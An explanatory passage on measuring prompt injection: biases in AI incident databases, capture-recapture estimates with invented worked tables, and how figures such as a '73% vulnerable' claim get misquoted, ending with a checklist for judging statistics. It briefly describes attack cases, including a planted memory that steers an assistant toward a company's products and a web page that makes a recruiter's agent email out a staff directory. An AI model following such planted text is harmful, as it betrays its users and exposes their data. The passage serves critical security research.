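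Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media to the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all of these reports are in English. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC's collection, followed by the United Kingdom with 6.5% and China with 5.9%. Some of this gap may be real, because many AI products launch first in the United States.

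A few contributors' habits can also affect how many incidents a database records. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 (84%) of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. If one of them set up a keyword alert for prompt injection, the number of entries could rise without any new attacks.

Richards and colleagues advise against using the number of reports attached to an incident as a measure of public interest, because a single contributor often submits many of them. One contributor told them that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting, or when time ran out.

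News coverage also favours sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that the main repositories favour acute, legally visible and alarming cases over harm that builds up slowly. Prompt injection can do both kinds of harm. The theft of $150,000 in cryptocurrency is newsworthy, but a planted memory that nudges an assistant towards one company's products for a year may never produce an event to report.

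### Estimating what two lists both miss

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much is missing from both. Suppose that list A has 60 attacks and list B has 40, with 12 on both, so that together they contain 88 different attacks. List A has 12 of the 40 attacks on list B, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all attacks, the total must be

$$\frac{60}{0.30} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

By this estimate, 112 attacks are on neither list. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones they catch again.

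The calculation requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Publicity violates this condition because a famous case will probably enter both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the next invented example, the lists again have 60 and 40 entries, with 12 on both, but the true total is 440.

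| | All attacks | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well publicised | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Little known | 420 | 45 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row could not tell that 200 is less than half the true number. But a researcher who can tell which cases were well publicised can calculate each group separately and get the right answers, $15 \times 12 / 9 = 20$ and $45 \times 28 / 3 = 420$. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) similarly divides incidents into groups, such as periods or regions, before estimating how many incidents every reporting system missed.

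The estimate can also be too high. If the lists share 12 attacks but a researcher recognises only 8 of the matches because the titles differ, the formula gives 300. The estimate is also too high when the lists cover different kinds of cases. An incident database that records harm to victims and a vulnerability list that records flaws will share few entries, even if together they miss few cases.

Doctors have used capture-recapture to correct comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to overlapping lists of American military personnel with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The recorded annual rates were 0.57 cases per 100,000 among those deployed in the 1991 Gulf War and 0.38 among the others, a ratio of 1.5. Adding the estimated missed cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The ratio rose to about 1.7 because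 the lists had missed a larger share of cases among the deployed. The estimates also depended on the statistical model, with six models giving totals of between 40 and 53 cases for the deployed group.

The same approach could in principle correct a comparison between email and web attacks. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping news sources, which would make them a poor pair for this method. A company's support tickets and an independent review of its agents' logs might be a better pair. Even then, the method can't reveal attacks that had no chance of entering either list, such as those that left no trace.

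### How figures lose their denominator

A figure can also change after publication, when people repeat it without the total, the conditions or the original unit. Retellings of Google's web scan show how quickly this happens. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious text without giving a base count, but noted that the activity showed limited sophistication.

SecurityWeek kept close to this, describing a 32% increase in malicious prompt injection "attempts" and repeating that the researchers had seen nothing particularly sophisticated. Last Week in AI (2026) also mentioned the low sophistication, but presented the increase as confirmation that adversaries were "actively probing production AI systems at scale". The scan can't support that, because text on a web page doesn't show which systems its author meant to target or whether any system visited the page.

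AI News (2026) went further and left out the figure. Its article opens by claiming that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", then gives a hypothetical example in which a job candidate's website makes a recruiter's agent email out the staff directory. Within days, the coverage had shifted from reporting that somebody had placed text on a page to claiming that agents had followed it as an instruction.

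The origin of the claim that 73% of AI systems are vulnerable to prompt injection is even less certain. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* applies the figure to production deployments "assessed during security audits, according to OWASP". Hive Security also credits OWASP and dates the assessments to 2025, but SoftwareSeni credits Cisco with finding weaknesses in 73% of audited deployments.

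Other versions of the 73% figure don't mention the audits. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) states that 73% of production deployments are vulnerable, citing a Cisco report. ENERGENAI attributes the same claim about production AI systems to OWASP's 2026 Top 10, which ranks risks using a vote and records of past cases. *The Hidden Attack Surface* (2026) states that "73% of production systems are vulnerable" without giving a source.

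These accounts disagree about who did the audits. Even the most detailed account omits the number of systems, how the auditors chose them and what they counted as a vulnerability. Aona's *AI Security Statistics 2026* points out that OWASP's 2025 Top 10 is a list of risks, not a survey of incidents, so prompt injection's first place on it is not a rate either.

When a statistic about audited deployments is quoted without mentioning the audits, readers can mistake it for the rate among all deployments. Suppose auditors examine 100 of 10,000 deployments, chosen because their owners are worried, and find 73 vulnerable. If 20% of the other 9,900 are vulnerable, the rate is 73% among audited deployments but about 20.5% among all deployments. Neither percentage measures incidents, because a vulnerable system may never have been attacked.

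An accurate percentage can mislead when it applies only to a subgroup of the sample. Aona gives an example from a study of 600 organisations by IBM and the Ponemon Institute. All 600 had already suffered a data breach. Of these, 13%, or about 78, reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that smaller group, or about 76 organisations, had no access controls for AI. Reporting this as "97% of companies have no access controls for AI" would wrongly extend a finding about those 78 organisations to all companies.

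### Questions to ask about a prompt injection statistic

- What is one unit: a placed text, a flagged message, a flaw, a followed instruction or a loss?
- What total was the count taken from, and how did anyone choose what went into it?
- Which cases would the source have refused, and would it refuse more from one channel than another?
- If software did the counting, how many of its findings did people check, and how many were wrong?
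- Could a prompt injection be filed under its consequence, or appear more than once?
- If the figure has risen, did the method stay the same, and how much did the use of AI agents grow?
- Does the original source make the same claim, with the same unit and the same total?
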